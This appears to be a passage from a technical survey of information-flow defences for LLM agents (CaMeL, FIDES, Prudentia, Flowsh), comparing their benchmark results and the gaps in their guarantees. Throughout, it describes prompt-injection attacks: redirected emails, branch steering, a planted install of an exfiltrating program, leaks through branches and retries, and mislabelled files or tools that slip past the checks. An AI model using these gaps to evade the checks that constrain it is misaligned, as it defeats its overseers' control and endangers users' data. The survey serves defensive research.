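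When the program reaches `send_email`, the policy might require that the recipient be allowed to read the attachment. The interpreter then sends the email if `address` holds Bob's address, but blocks the call if it holds a stranger's. It can do this without detecting the injection or the quarantined model's wrong answer.

`address` has the same sources whether or not anyone has tampered with the notes. A policy that accepted only addresses from trusted sources would therefore also refuse the legitimate request, because the user told the assistant to get the address from the notes. Willison describes a compromise for a similar task, in which the assistant emails known addresses without asking and checks with the user about any others.

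Even a good policy can miss some attacks. If an injection changes `name` instead of `address`, Bob may get the wrong document, and the policy will allow it if Bob has permission to read that document too. The policy can also block legitimate work. If the user has never shared the document with anyone, Bob isn't among its readers, and the interpreter will refuse to send it unless the user makes an exception.

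Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain these policies, and that people may stop reading approval requests if they get too many. Claude Code's 97% acceptance rate suggests that the second problem is serious for any design that relies on asking people for approval. *CaMeLoT* adds that a CaMeL policy applies to one tool call at a time, so it cannot naturally express a rule about a whole run, such as a requirement that every booking eventually leads to a confirmation.

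### Which routes this covers

In the wiki example, a CaMeL agent would keep the upgrade notes in variables whether they came from the fetch tool, the shell or a saved file, because all three routes produce tool results. The designer wouldn't need to list the routes or put a filter on each one, which brings the design much closer to complete mediation.

The remaining routes lead directly into the privileged model's prompt. A harness that automatically adds a project's instruction file or stored notes to the prompt would let untrusted text in. CaMeL also treats tool descriptions as trusted, although an outside company may have written them. Willison warned that users can also let untrusted text in by pasting it from somewhere else.

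CaMeL also tracks labels only inside its interpreter. Suppose one tool saves the wiki page to disk and another later opens it as an ordinary project file. The privileged model still doesn't read the text, but the second tool may label it as trusted, and a policy would then rely on the wrong label. Flowsh deals with this by keeping labels on files.

The separation also has a privacy benefit, because the company that runs the privileged model receives the user's request but none of the tool results. The quarantined model has an easier job, so it could be a smaller model on the user's own computer.

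### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel software. Testers can plant injections in the tool results. The first version of the CaMeL paper reported that CaMeL solved 67% of the tasks. The revised version reported 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Other researchers have measured much larger losses. *AutoDojo* (2026), a study of how well defences hold up on several models, covers three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. These are its results for three of the models when nobody was attacking:

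| Model | Tasks solved without a defence | Tasks solved with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% |

CaMeL did stop nearly all the attacks, which succeeded less than 2% of the time against each of these models. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the full benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it solved only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw solved 59. SecureClaw is a competing system, and the test used an adapted version of CaMeL's code, so the results may understate CaMeL's performance.

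A low attack rate can also be misleading, because an agent that stops early doesn't carry out the injection. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined CaMeL's runs with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and found that the programs were valid and ran without errors but often left the user's task unfinished.

CaMeL seems to reduce task success less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment. One agent divided each task among four others, and every agent ran CaMeL. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks solved by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

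Another test used 949 attacks per model on a version of AgentDojo with several agents. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, and from 1.5% to zero for Fable 5. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. In every attack that still succeeded with CaMeL, one agent had passed untrusted text to another as part of an instruction.

So for the strongest models, these attacks alone would hardly justify CaMeL's drawbacks. But the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model, and people succeeded against every model they attacked in the competition Dziemian and colleagues ran. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on whether a model has learned to resist a particular kind of injection.

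Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so their figures mostly measure how much performance is lost by fixing the plan in advance. Policies can reduce performance much more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching them on halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL solved, to 37.5%. That group contains only 16 tasks, so the exact figure is uncertain. But it would be a mistake to credit CaMeL with both its task scores without policies and the protection that policies provide, because without policies nothing stops Bob's document from going to the wrong address.

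### Tasks that a fixed plan can't do

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the failures happened because the program was fixed before the agent had seen any data, and the data then showed that another step was needed. An ordinary agent would call another tool at that point.

The library upgrade shows why this is hard to avoid. The privileged model can write a program that renames a setting in the project if the notes list it as renamed, because it can guess that upgrade notes might include such a change. But if the notes call for running a conversion script that the model didn't anticipate, the program has no branch for it. The user may well want the agent to follow the notes, but an agent that can take new steps from the notes can also take them from an injection.

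Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe this as a fundamental limit for tasks in which the untrusted data sets out the steps. A request to "do what the email asks" is the clearest example. FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, is more flexible because it plans one action at a time and lets the planner inspect some variables.

A fixed plan also fails in less obvious ways. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output without having seen any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output format to every tool. They also found that in some runs, an agent that couldn't get data for the requested machine or dates returned data for similar ones instead, and the program that had requested the data continued as normal.

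Foerster and colleagues tested how far planning ahead can go by adapting CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model can't look at the screen, so its program has to allow for whatever might appear there. The programs became much longer:

| Average per program | AgentDojo | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 41 |
| Branches | 4 | 40 |

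About half of each computer-use plan consisted of fallbacks that didn't run. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of ordinary agents built on leading commercial models. That is more than one might expect from a model that plans without seeing the screen, but probably not enough for most users.

Attackers can also exploit these branches, in an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, a program might include a step for closing cookie notices. If an advertisement looks like a cookie notice, the quarantined model may report the advertisement's position, and the program will click there. The attacker has influenced which planned action runs and where, without adding a new one.

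Policies help less here than with email. A policy can compare an email's recipient with a document's readers, but a click is just a pair of coordinates. The same click could close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

### Programs without labels

Agents can also write programs to call tools for reasons unrelated to security. In the system that *DADL* (Dunkel, 2026) presents, the main reason is to save space in the context. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and the harness usually puts a description of every tool in the context. Descriptions of the 1,833 tools in Dunkel's collection would take about 142,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. In what Dunkel calls Code Mode, the model gets two tools, which take about 1,000 tokens to describe. One searches the collection, and the other runs a JavaScript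 program that can call any tool in it.

In one of Dunkel's examples, a program fetches the open bug reports for a software project, drops those somebody is already working on, and returns the number, title and web address of each remaining report. The full reports stay inside the program, much as they would in CaMeL.

The resemblance is superficial, though. The program's result includes bug report titles, which anyone who can file a report can choose, and it goes back to the same model that writes the next program. The variables also have no labels, so a program can pass a stranger's text from one tool to another without any record of where it came from. A filter that scans what the model reads would check the titles but not the text that moved between tools inside the program.

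Code Mode also changes what permissions can control. With ordinary tool calls, a user can allow an agent to read bug reports but forbid it to delete a project, because these are separate tools. In Code Mode, software outside Dunkel's system can detect only a request to run a program. Dunkel acknowledges that per-tool permissions can no longer be set from outside and approval screens and logs designed for single tool calls have to change.

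The checks therefore have to happen while the program runs, and Dunkel's own system checks each operation this way. Each tool can have an access level, such as "read", "write" or "dangerous", which the system compares with the user's role. If the user isn't allowed to delete projects, the deletion fails even in the middle of a program.

This safeguard checks who is calling a tool and how dangerous the tool is, but unlike CaMeL's policies, it doesn't check where the arguments came from. In Bob's case, the user is allowed to read the notes and send email, so both operations would pass, and the document would still go to the stranger. Dunkel also notes that an injection could lead the model to write a program that combines permitted operations in an unexpected order.

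### Machine-checked verdicts

CaMeL's designers argued for its security without a formal proof. In November 2026, Dongol published proofs, all checked by the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, about simplified agents of this kind. Each proof compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but never obeys an injection. The agent counts as leaking if an injection lets an attacker tell apart two versions of the user's private data that the attacker couldn't have told apart through the reference agent.

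In three of the examples, the agent reads a user's private notes and an email from the attacker, and a quarantined model answers a question about them.

| Agent | What it sends to the attacker | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, no labels | The quarantined model's reply | Leaks |
| Two models with labels | The same reply, if the label allows it | Secure, but it never sends a reply |
| Two models with labels, and a branch | The number 1 or 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks |

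The unlabelled agent leaks because an injection can get the quarantined model to quote the notes in its reply. Bob's case has the same weakness, but here the attacker obtains private data by changing a message's content instead of its recipient.

Labels stop this leak. The quarantined model received the private notes, so its reply is also labelled private, and the agent blocks it. The proof holds however the quarantined model behaves. But the interpreter can't detect whether a reply contains anything from the notes, so it also blocks replies that don't. The labelled agent is secure because it sends nothing, and it still leaks if the attacker can see the contents of blocked messages, for example in an error report.

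Labels on data can miss information that leaks through an agent's choice between branches. The branching agent sends either 1 or 0, and both pass the check because neither is private. But the quarantined model's answer decides which number the agent sends, and an injection can make that answer depend on the notes. The attacker then learns one fact about the notes from the number.

Dongol modelled CaMeL's normal mode and left its strict mode for later work. The strict mode is designed to close this gap by labelling values according to the conditions that led to them.

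Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL refuses to send an email inside a branch that depends on a secret. They also found that it can miss the indirect flow Denning described, in which a variable reveals a secret because an assignment didn't run. CaMeL misses this because it marks the variable as secret only if the assignment runs.

There is another gap outside the interpreter. CaMeL runs its interpreter inside an ordinary loop that retries after a failure, and the loop doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret a little at a time.

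Garby and colleagues propose a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value has a label and the interpreter calls the model. They proved in Lean, another proof assistant, that untrusted data can't influence trusted results and secrets can't influence public ones unless a program explicitly allows it. The proof covers every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running, but it doesn't rule out influence through whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent built this way solved about as many as CaMeL without its policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

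## FIDES: labelling the whole conversation

FIDES, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2025, keeps the ordinary agent loop instead of using CaMeL's fixed plan, and labels the conversation as a whole. Once the model has read text that a stranger could have written, FIDES treats everything the model does next as possibly influenced by that stranger and blocks actions that require trust.

### The labelled loop

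In the formal model, an agent consists of a language model, a set of tools, a datastore holding everything the tools can read or change, and a planner, the software that manages the conversation. The planner receives one message at a time and either sends the conversation to the model, calls a tool the model has requested, or finishes with a reply to the user. The simplest version, called the basic planner, adds every tool result to the conversation in full, as most agents do.

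Each message has a label with two parts: integrity, which is either trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality, which is the set of people who may read the message. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a related system, traces the two parts to older security models. Bell–LaPadula keeps sensitive data from people not authorized to read it, and Biba keeps unreliable data from influencing actions that need reliable inputs. By default, the developer's instructions and the user's request start out trusted and readable by everyone.

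After *n* messages, the label of the whole conversation, or context label, is the join of all the messages' labels:

ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

FIDES gives this label to whatever the model writes next, including its tool calls. A single untrusted web page makes a conversation with forty trusted messages untrusted, even if the model ignored the page. As the conversation grows, the label can become more restrictive but never less. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which builds similar checks into a programming language, uses the older term "low watermark" for this kind of policy.

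The label on a tool's result is also a join of the labels of the call, its arguments and everything in the datastore that the tool may read. Anything the tool may write gets the same label. So if an agent reads the wiki page and then saves a note, the note is untrusted too, and stays untrusted when a tool reads it back.

Security engineers call the drawback label creep. *RTBAS* (2025) describes how one tainted item restricts the whole history, so the system flags harmless calls and keeps asking users to confirm them. Some systems, including NeuroTaint, estimate which text actually influenced the model. This allows more permissive labels, but security then depends on the estimate being right.

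### Two policies

FIDES checks labels just before each tool call. Its designers give two basic policies:

1. The trust policy covers consequential actions, such as paying a bill. A call may run only if the join of the call's own label and the labels of all its arguments is trusted.
2. The reader policy covers actions that send data somewhere. If *S* is the set of people allowed to read the data and *R* is the set of recipients, the call may run only if every member of *R* is also in *S*.

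The reader policy limits the damage from an injection. The injection can still determine the agent's next action, but the agent can't send data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. The trust policy alone lets the agent send data to people who couldn't previously read it, but only when trusted inputs led to that decision. Researchers call this robust declassification. An agent that enforces both policies sends data only when trusted inputs led to the call and the recipients already have permission to read it.

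The reader policy also catches mistakes that involve no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see them yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

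The agent therefore can't reply to Marco without approval, even if its reply doesn't mention sales. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the intersection would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply without approval.

### Summarising project emails for a manager

Suppose Ana asks an agent to summarise her three latest emails about a project and send the summary to her manager, Maya. Two are from colleagues, Ben and Chloe, who each wrote to both Ana and Maya. The third is from Dev, a supplier, who wrote only to Ana. The harness treats email text as untrusted and uses each email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it.

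With the basic planner, the labels develop like this:

| Step | Integrity of the conversation | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana makes her request | Trusted | Everyone |
| The model asks to read the emails | Trusted | Everyone |
| The harness adds the emails to the conversation | Untrusted | Ana |
| The model writes a summary and proposes sending it to Maya | Untrusted | Ana |

Both policies block the last step. The model proposed the email after reading untrusted text, and Maya doesn't have permission to read Dev's message. Nobody has attacked the agent, but it can't do what Ana asked.

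FIDES keeps the emails out of the conversation by borrowing variables and a quarantined model from the Dual LLM pattern:

| Step | Label of the conversation | What the variable holds, and its label |
|---|---|---|
| Ana makes her request | Trusted, everyone | No variable yet |
| A tool reads the emails | Trusted, everyone | `emails`: untrusted, Ana |
| The quarantined model summarises them | Trusted, everyone | `summary`: untrusted, Ana |
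| The model proposes sending `summary` to Maya | Trusted, everyone | `summary`: untrusted, Ana |

The model has now chosen the tool and the recipient without reading any untrusted text, but the trust policy stated above would still block the call because the body of the email is an untrusted argument. FIDES can apply a finer rule that requires the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted but accepts an untrusted body.

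Maya still isn't allowed to read Dev's email, so the reader policy on its own would also block the call. In the FIDES experiments, an email could go out if it passed either check. Under that rule Maya gets the summary, because Ana's request led to the decision to send it. That seems reasonable for a manager, though Dev might object. An injection in one of the emails can still make the summary wrong or empty, but it can't change who receives it.

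### Hiding results and inspecting them

A planner that hides every result in a variable would be safe but would often lack information it needs. FIDES hides a result only if adding it would make the context label more restrictive. When a tool returns structured data, FIDES applies this rule to each part separately. If a bank's transaction record has a trusted date and amount but an untrusted description, the model sees the date, the amount and the name of a variable that holds the description.

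The model can also inspect a variable, which adds the variable's contents to the conversation. The context label then becomes the join of its old value and the variable's label. If Ana's agent inspects Dev's email, it can adapt its plan to what Dev wrote, but the conversation becomes untrusted and the agent can no longer use consequential tools unless a person approves.

The FIDES paper sorts tasks by whether the agent needs to see the data to choose its next action. The agent can forward three emails without reading them. A model must read them to summarise them, but the quarantined model can do that, and the plan stays the same whatever the emails contain. The task "create a calendar event if someone has asked for a meeting" is data-dependent, because the next action depends on what the emails contain.

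For data-dependent tasks, FIDES can ask the quarantined model a question with a restricted answer. For example, the main model can use a yes-or-no answer to check whether there is a meeting request. If there is one, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which goes to the calendar tool without entering the conversation.

### What a yes-or-no answer can carry

FIDES adds the type of an answer to its label and orders types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a fixed list to free text. A policy can then make an exception for untrusted answers in a narrow format, which amounts to endorsing them as safe enough to act on. The designers reason that a yes or no is unlikely to deliver an injection.

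But a yes-or-no answer still gives an attacker one bit of influence. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to check a hotel's rating and book a stay if the rating is above 4. Under a policy that accepts a yes-or-no answer, a planted review could turn a no into a yes. It couldn't redirect the booking to another hotel or change the dates, since both come from the user's request. A designer should accept such answers only where the user could tolerate either outcome.

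The answer can also reveal a fact about private data, as in Dongol's branching agent. The type label also doesn't record how many questions were asked. The join of two yes-or-no types is still yes-or-no, so ten answers have the same type as one, even though together they can distinguish 1,024 cases. An agent that can ask many questions needs a separate limit on the number of questions.

The FIDES experiments on AgentDojo left out restricted formats because most tasks there didn't need them. The results below are therefore evidence for the labels and variables but not for this exception.

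### Results on AgentDojo

The designers tested several planners with GPT-4o, against the AgentDojo attack that had worked best on that model. These are the numbers of successful injections after they had checked AgentDojo's automatic verdicts by hand:

| Planner | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | 152 | 0 |
| Tool filter, which removes tools the task doesn't seem to need | 20 | Not tested |
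| Variable passing, which hides untrusted results and can't inspect them | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

With policies off, FIDES did about as well as the tool filter. The FIDES model could inspect untrusted text and then call any tool, so most of FIDES's guarantees come from the policy checks rather than the variables. Variable passing resisted every attack even without policies because its model never reads untrusted text, which also makes it the least capable planner.

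The zeros depend on two choices. AgentDojo doesn't supply labels, so the designers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This meant every attack was labelled correctly, which an engineer can't count on elsewhere. The designers also didn't count injections that changed only what the agent said. One of these got the agent to recommend a particular place to the user, which broke neither policy, though a traveller who followed the recommendation might still consider the attack successful.

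The policies cost a lot of completed tasks. This table gives the share that each planner completed with policies on and no attack:

| Tasks | Basic, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | Basic, o1 | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 37.0% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 73.0% | 41.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 37.5% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 20.0% | 47.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Average of the four groups | 41.9% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

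FIDES therefore led the basic planner by about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. The basic planner did better on travel because many of those tasks use tools that are allowed to run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no private data leaks. Variables gave FIDES little advantage there, and GPT-4o often handled them badly.

The basic planner without policies averaged about 84% with either model, roughly 34 points higher than the protected agent with GPT-4o and 23 points higher with o1. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes with variables.

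A better model can't recover all of the loss, though. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks are data-dependent, and the policies block many of them on purpose. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the agent has to read the file to find out what to pay, but after reading it, the agent is no longer allowed to make payments. With o1, FIDES was already close to the 56% or 57% that the designers expected a perfect model to reach in those two groups. The match is partly luck, because a few data-dependent tasks succeeded in unintended ways.

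AgentDojo's attacks are also dated. *Language-Based Agent Control* reports that none of the benchmark's 105 Slack attacks succeeded against CaMeL or its own agent, ELBA, on any model tested, even with policies off. In the FIDES experiments, 60 Slack attacks had succeeded against the basic planner. CaMeL and ELBA both separate untrusted text from planning, so the result doesn't show how well the models themselves resist attacks. But since none of the attacks succeed against these agents even without policies, they can't be used to measure how much protection the policies add.

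### Planning for fewer interruptions

The harness can ask a person to approve a blocked call, so the task doesn't have to end there. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (February 2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, who include several of FIDES's designers, examine how often an agent would need to ask. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to systems like FIDES because researchers compared protected agents that never asked for help with unprotected agents that could do anything. Many real products ask for approval before consequential actions, and labels can show which of those requests are unnecessary.

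Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure both the share of attack-free tasks an agent completes with at most a given number of approvals and the total number of approvals across all the tasks it completes. The total leaves out failed tasks, in which agents often kept retrying blocked actions, so a real user would see more requests than it includes.

Prudentia is an agent that runs on top of FIDES and keeps its checks. FIDES doesn't give its model the policies, so the model may inspect a variable even when this will block the next step. Prudentia adds each tool's policy to the tool's description and tells the model the consequences of inspecting a variable. Before inspecting one, the model has to write down the reason and the tool calls it expects to make afterwards.

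Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which changes its label to trusted. Suppose an email lists ten tasks that each need a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, the user has to approve ten calls, but if the user endorses the email first, the agent can do all ten tasks without asking again. The agent doesn't need endorsement to read text when it only has to show the user information, since no consequential action will follow.

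These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-5, the newest model in the study, though no longer a current one:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic, asks only when a policy check fails | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
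| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia needed about one approval for every eleven tasks it completed, and FIDES about one for every two. The improvement depends on the model, because telling a model about the policies helps only if it can take them into account when it plans. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, against 50.3% for FIDES, and needed three times as many approvals.

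The study assumes that people approve harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. The second part is doubtful, because Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Fewer requests might make people more careful, but Kolluri and colleagues didn't test this with real users. Endorsement also makes each mistake more serious. If ten calls would each need approval, wrongly endorsing the email removes the check from all of them instead of letting one bad action through.

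FIDES deliberately omits a similar option for confidentiality, which would let a user mark private data as safe to share in general. Whether sharing is appropriate depends on who will receive the data, so the user still has to approve each call.

Prudentia did even better on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. WASP has 84 tests, with injections placed on simulated GitLab and Reddit pages. Attacks diverted the unprotected agent in 15% to 29% of the GitLab tests and 36% to 61% of the Reddit tests, depending on the model. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. But users only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither task required it to read what strangers had written. Variables handle such tasks easily, but few people use a browsing agent only for those.

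The extra planning also costs money. With GPT-4o, FIDES cost between 1.6 and 4.3 times as much per task as the basic planner with labels, and Prudentia between 3.8 and 10.3 times as much. Even the most expensive group averaged about 6 cents per task, so for many uses the cost probably matters less than the delay from extra turns.

### What the guarantee assumes

The FIDES paper proves that its labelled loop satisfies a property called explicit secrecy. If the exact sequence of tool calls that an agent made is run on two datastores that differ only in their private data, the public data must come out the same in both. This means that no call in the sequence copies private data into a public place.

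The proof takes the sequence of tool calls as given, so it doesn't cover what the choice of calls reveals. If an agent books a large meeting room only when a private email mentions layoffs, anyone who can see the room calendar can learn something about the email. Preventing this completely would mean forbidding nearly all public actions after the agent reads anything private, which the designers judged too restrictive. They also leave out clues such as how long a call takes.

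FIDES also depends on someone labelling each source correctly, and everyday actions can make those labels wrong. FIDES may infer an email's readers from its address lines, though the recipients may have forwarded it to others. Microsoft reports that GitHub's Model Context Protocol server labels files from public repositories untrusted and files from private ones trusted. If a colleague copies the wiki's upgrade notes into a private repository, that rule labels the stranger's text trusted. The agent then keeps all its tools, and every later check uses the wrong label.

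Like CaMeL, FIDES trusts tool descriptions, and it has the same gap for project instruction files unless the harness gives them their own label. It also trusts the tools themselves, so a tool that misreports what it reads or writes produces wrong labels.

Microsoft has started to put FIDES into its products, where the default for missing labels matters a great deal. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. In its example, an agent that sorts bug reports reads a public report asking it to post a private file as a comment. The conversation is then labelled untrusted and public. The agent may still open the file, but that makes the conversation private, so the framework blocks the comment. It would also block an attempt to change a file, because the conversation is untrusted.

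The comment tool in this example checks only for private data. If the agent hasn't read anything private, a stranger's instruction can still lead it to post a public comment. To prevent that, the developer would have to add a trust requirement to the tool, but the agent could then no longer answer bug reports without approval.

If a developer forgets to label a tool, Agent Framework treats its results as trusted and public, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. Microsoft is considering a stricter rule and has asked developers for their views. In the wiki example, suppose the developer labels the fetch tool untrusted but forgets the shell. The agent can no longer take consequential actions after reading the upgrade notes with the fetch tool, but it still can if it downloads the same page with `curl`. FIDES never has to recognise an injection, yet the same path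 that bypasses a filter on the fetch tool bypasses it here.

The experimental version of GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, has a similar gap. It maintains a context label, but Microsoft acknowledges that the built-in policies so far cover only selected tools from GitHub's own server.

FIDES is harder to apply to the shell than to most tools. It requires knowing what a tool may read and write, and a shell command could read or write almost anything the user can. A developer could safely label all shell output untrusted, but then even a directory listing would either go into a variable or restrict the rest of the session. To label output more precisely, the harness has to work out what each command reads and writes, as Flowsh does.

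## Flowsh: tracking labels through shell commands and files

Nobody can reliably predict what a shell command will read or write. For example, `pytest` runs all the test code in a project, which can open files, contact servers and start other programs. Flowsh, a shell for agents from November 2026, runs the command in isolation instead of trying to predict its behavior. It records what the command reads and uses the resulting label to decide which of the command's effects may go ahead. In *FLOWSH*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) present it as a way to extend information-flow control to the shell. Four of them also worked on FIDES.

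### What a command doesn't reveal

Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find published work related to a private project and compare the two. One of the papers contains a planted instruction to install a comparison program. When the agent tries to run that program on the project's design file, an approval prompt shows the names of the program and the file. The prompt doesn't show that the program will send the file to a stranger's server, so the user may well approve.

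A fixed sandbox doesn't solve the problem either. If it allows enough network access for the agent to find papers, the design file may also leak. If it blocks the network or the private file, the agent can't do the comparison.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, measured how much a harness misses when it checks only tool calls. They took 38 rules from the instruction files of real software projects, such as a rule to run the tests before committing code, and produced 114 violations. The agent broke some rules directly through a tool call, and others through a script or a harmless-looking file that contained the forbidden action. They tested three checks: a set of text patterns, a language model that reviewed each call, and FIDES. Each check detected between 34% and 40% of the violations, and all three dealt with almost none of those in harmless-looking files.

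ActPlane, which tracks labels in the operating system's kernel, detected 77.2% and slowed ordinary work by 1.9% to 8.4%. Zheng and colleagues designed the benchmark to expose this weakness in other systems, so the overall rates don't show how often agents break rules indirectly in practice. The near-total failure on hidden actions is more informative, because a better pattern or a better label on the tool call wouldn't have revealed what the program did.

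### Large results that become files

Harnesses also save tool results as files, which makes it easier to lose track of where text came from. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, when a successful command in Claude Code prints more than about 30,000 characters, the harness saves the output in the session's folder. The model receives the file's location and a short preview, and can read or search the file for the rest. If a command fails, the model gets an excerpt of about 10,000 characters and no file.

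Katz writes in *Dynamic context discovery* that Cursor, another coding agent, handles long shell output and results from external tools the same way. Cursor also keeps the conversation history in files, so the agent can look up details after the harness replaces older messages with a summary.

This saves space in the context without discarding information the agent may need, but text from one source now reaches the model by two routes. If the agent downloads long upgrade notes from the wiki with `curl`, the model sees the preview as shell output and later reads the rest from a local file. A harness that labels shell output untrusted might treat the saved copy as an ordinary project file.

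This may do no harm within one conversation, because the preview has already made the conversation untrusted. It matters more if the harness hid the preview in a variable, or if a later session opens the file.

Flowsh addresses this by storing labels with files. Kim and colleagues built a harness that saves large results in the same way, and a library that lets the harness store each result's label with the file. When one of the harness's own tools opens the file, the tool can use the library to reload the label.

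### How Flowsh monitors a command

Flowsh runs every command in a new sandbox. The command and any programs it starts can exchange information with the rest of the computer only through files and a single network proxy, so Flowsh only has to monitor those two channels. `curl`, a Python script and a compiled program all have to use them.

A small program in the Linux kernel records each file that a process opens for reading. It identifies each file by the file system's internal number, so giving a file a second name doesn't change its label. If records arrive too quickly, Flowsh pauses the command to catch up. If Flowsh still loses a record, it fails closed by giving the command the most restrictive label, as though the command might have read anything.

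Nguyen and colleagues showed that file names can carry injections too, so Flowsh gives each folder a separate label for its file names. If a command lists a folder whose file names came from a stranger, the command becomes untrusted even if it opens none of the files.

The network proxy identifies each server before the command receives any data from it. So if a command downloads a script and runs it immediately, Flowsh labels the command untrusted before the script starts. The proxy also checks outgoing requests, including those that only fetch a page, because a web address can carry private text to the server's owner.

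File changes go into a temporary layer over the real file system. The command can use its changed files while it runs, but other programs can't see them until Flowsh has checked them. Flowsh can't treat network requests this way because nobody can take back information once a server has received it, so the proxy has to decide whether to allow each request before sending it.

When Flowsh applies the changes, it stores a label in each file's extended attributes, where Linux keeps extra metadata. The label remains after the session ends or the computer restarts. The command can't give its own files a better label, because Flowsh removes any label the command writes and stores the correct one. If the command changed an existing file, the new label is the join of the file's old label and the command's label.

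Files with no stored label get a default label that the user configures. Kim and colleagues set this default to untrusted and readable only by the user, the opposite of Agent Framework's default for unlabelled tools.

Flowsh's guarantee doesn't cover programs that run outside it. If the user's editor writes a stranger's text into a file labelled trusted, Flowsh would presumably keep the old label and treat the text as trusted.

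### The label of a command

Flowsh uses the same two-part labels as FIDES. Kim and colleagues call data public if everyone may read it and private if only some people may. The label of a command *c* is

ℓ(c) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ⨆ ℓ(f) ⊔ ⨆ ℓ(e)

where *f* runs over all the files the command accessed and *e* over all the servers it connected to. The large symbol ⨆ means the join of the labels of all those files or servers. ℓ(context) is the label of the agent's conversation when it issued the command. ℓ(arguments) applies only if the harness inserted the contents of labelled variables into the command.

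The formula gives the command's label when it finishes. The label starts with the context and arguments and becomes more restrictive as the command opens files and contacts servers.

Suppose an agent has read only the user's request, so its context is trusted and public. The user wants to know whether the library upgrade affects a private design. The agent runs one command that downloads the wiki page and then opens the design file, which only the user and the research team may read.

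| Event | Label of the command afterwards |
|---|---|
| The command starts | Trusted, public |
| It connects to the wiki | Untrusted, public |
| It opens the design file | Untrusted, private |

The request to the wiki goes out because the command hasn't read anything private yet. With the policies that Kim and colleagues used in their tests, these are the decisions on what the command might do after opening the design file:

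| Effect | What the policy accepts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Write to the working folder | Any label | Allowed |
| Change a protected file | A trusted label, public or private | Needs approval |
| Send a request to a public server | A label that is trusted, public or both | Blocked |

Flowsh lets the command write a comparison to the working folder because the file stays on the computer and keeps its label. Any command that later opens the file is also labeled untrusted and private.

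Protected files include Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically, and the shell's start-up file. Their contents can run later without the user noticing, so text from a stranger shouldn't influence them. A trusted command may write private data to these files, since the protection isn't meant for privacy.

Flowsh blocks further requests to public servers once the command has read both the wiki page and the design file, including a request to the wiki for a second page. It would allow the request if the command had read only the wiki page, because the command would have nothing private to reveal. It would also allow the request if the command had read only the design file, because no stranger could have influenced the decision to send it. FIDES makes the same exception for trusted decisions.

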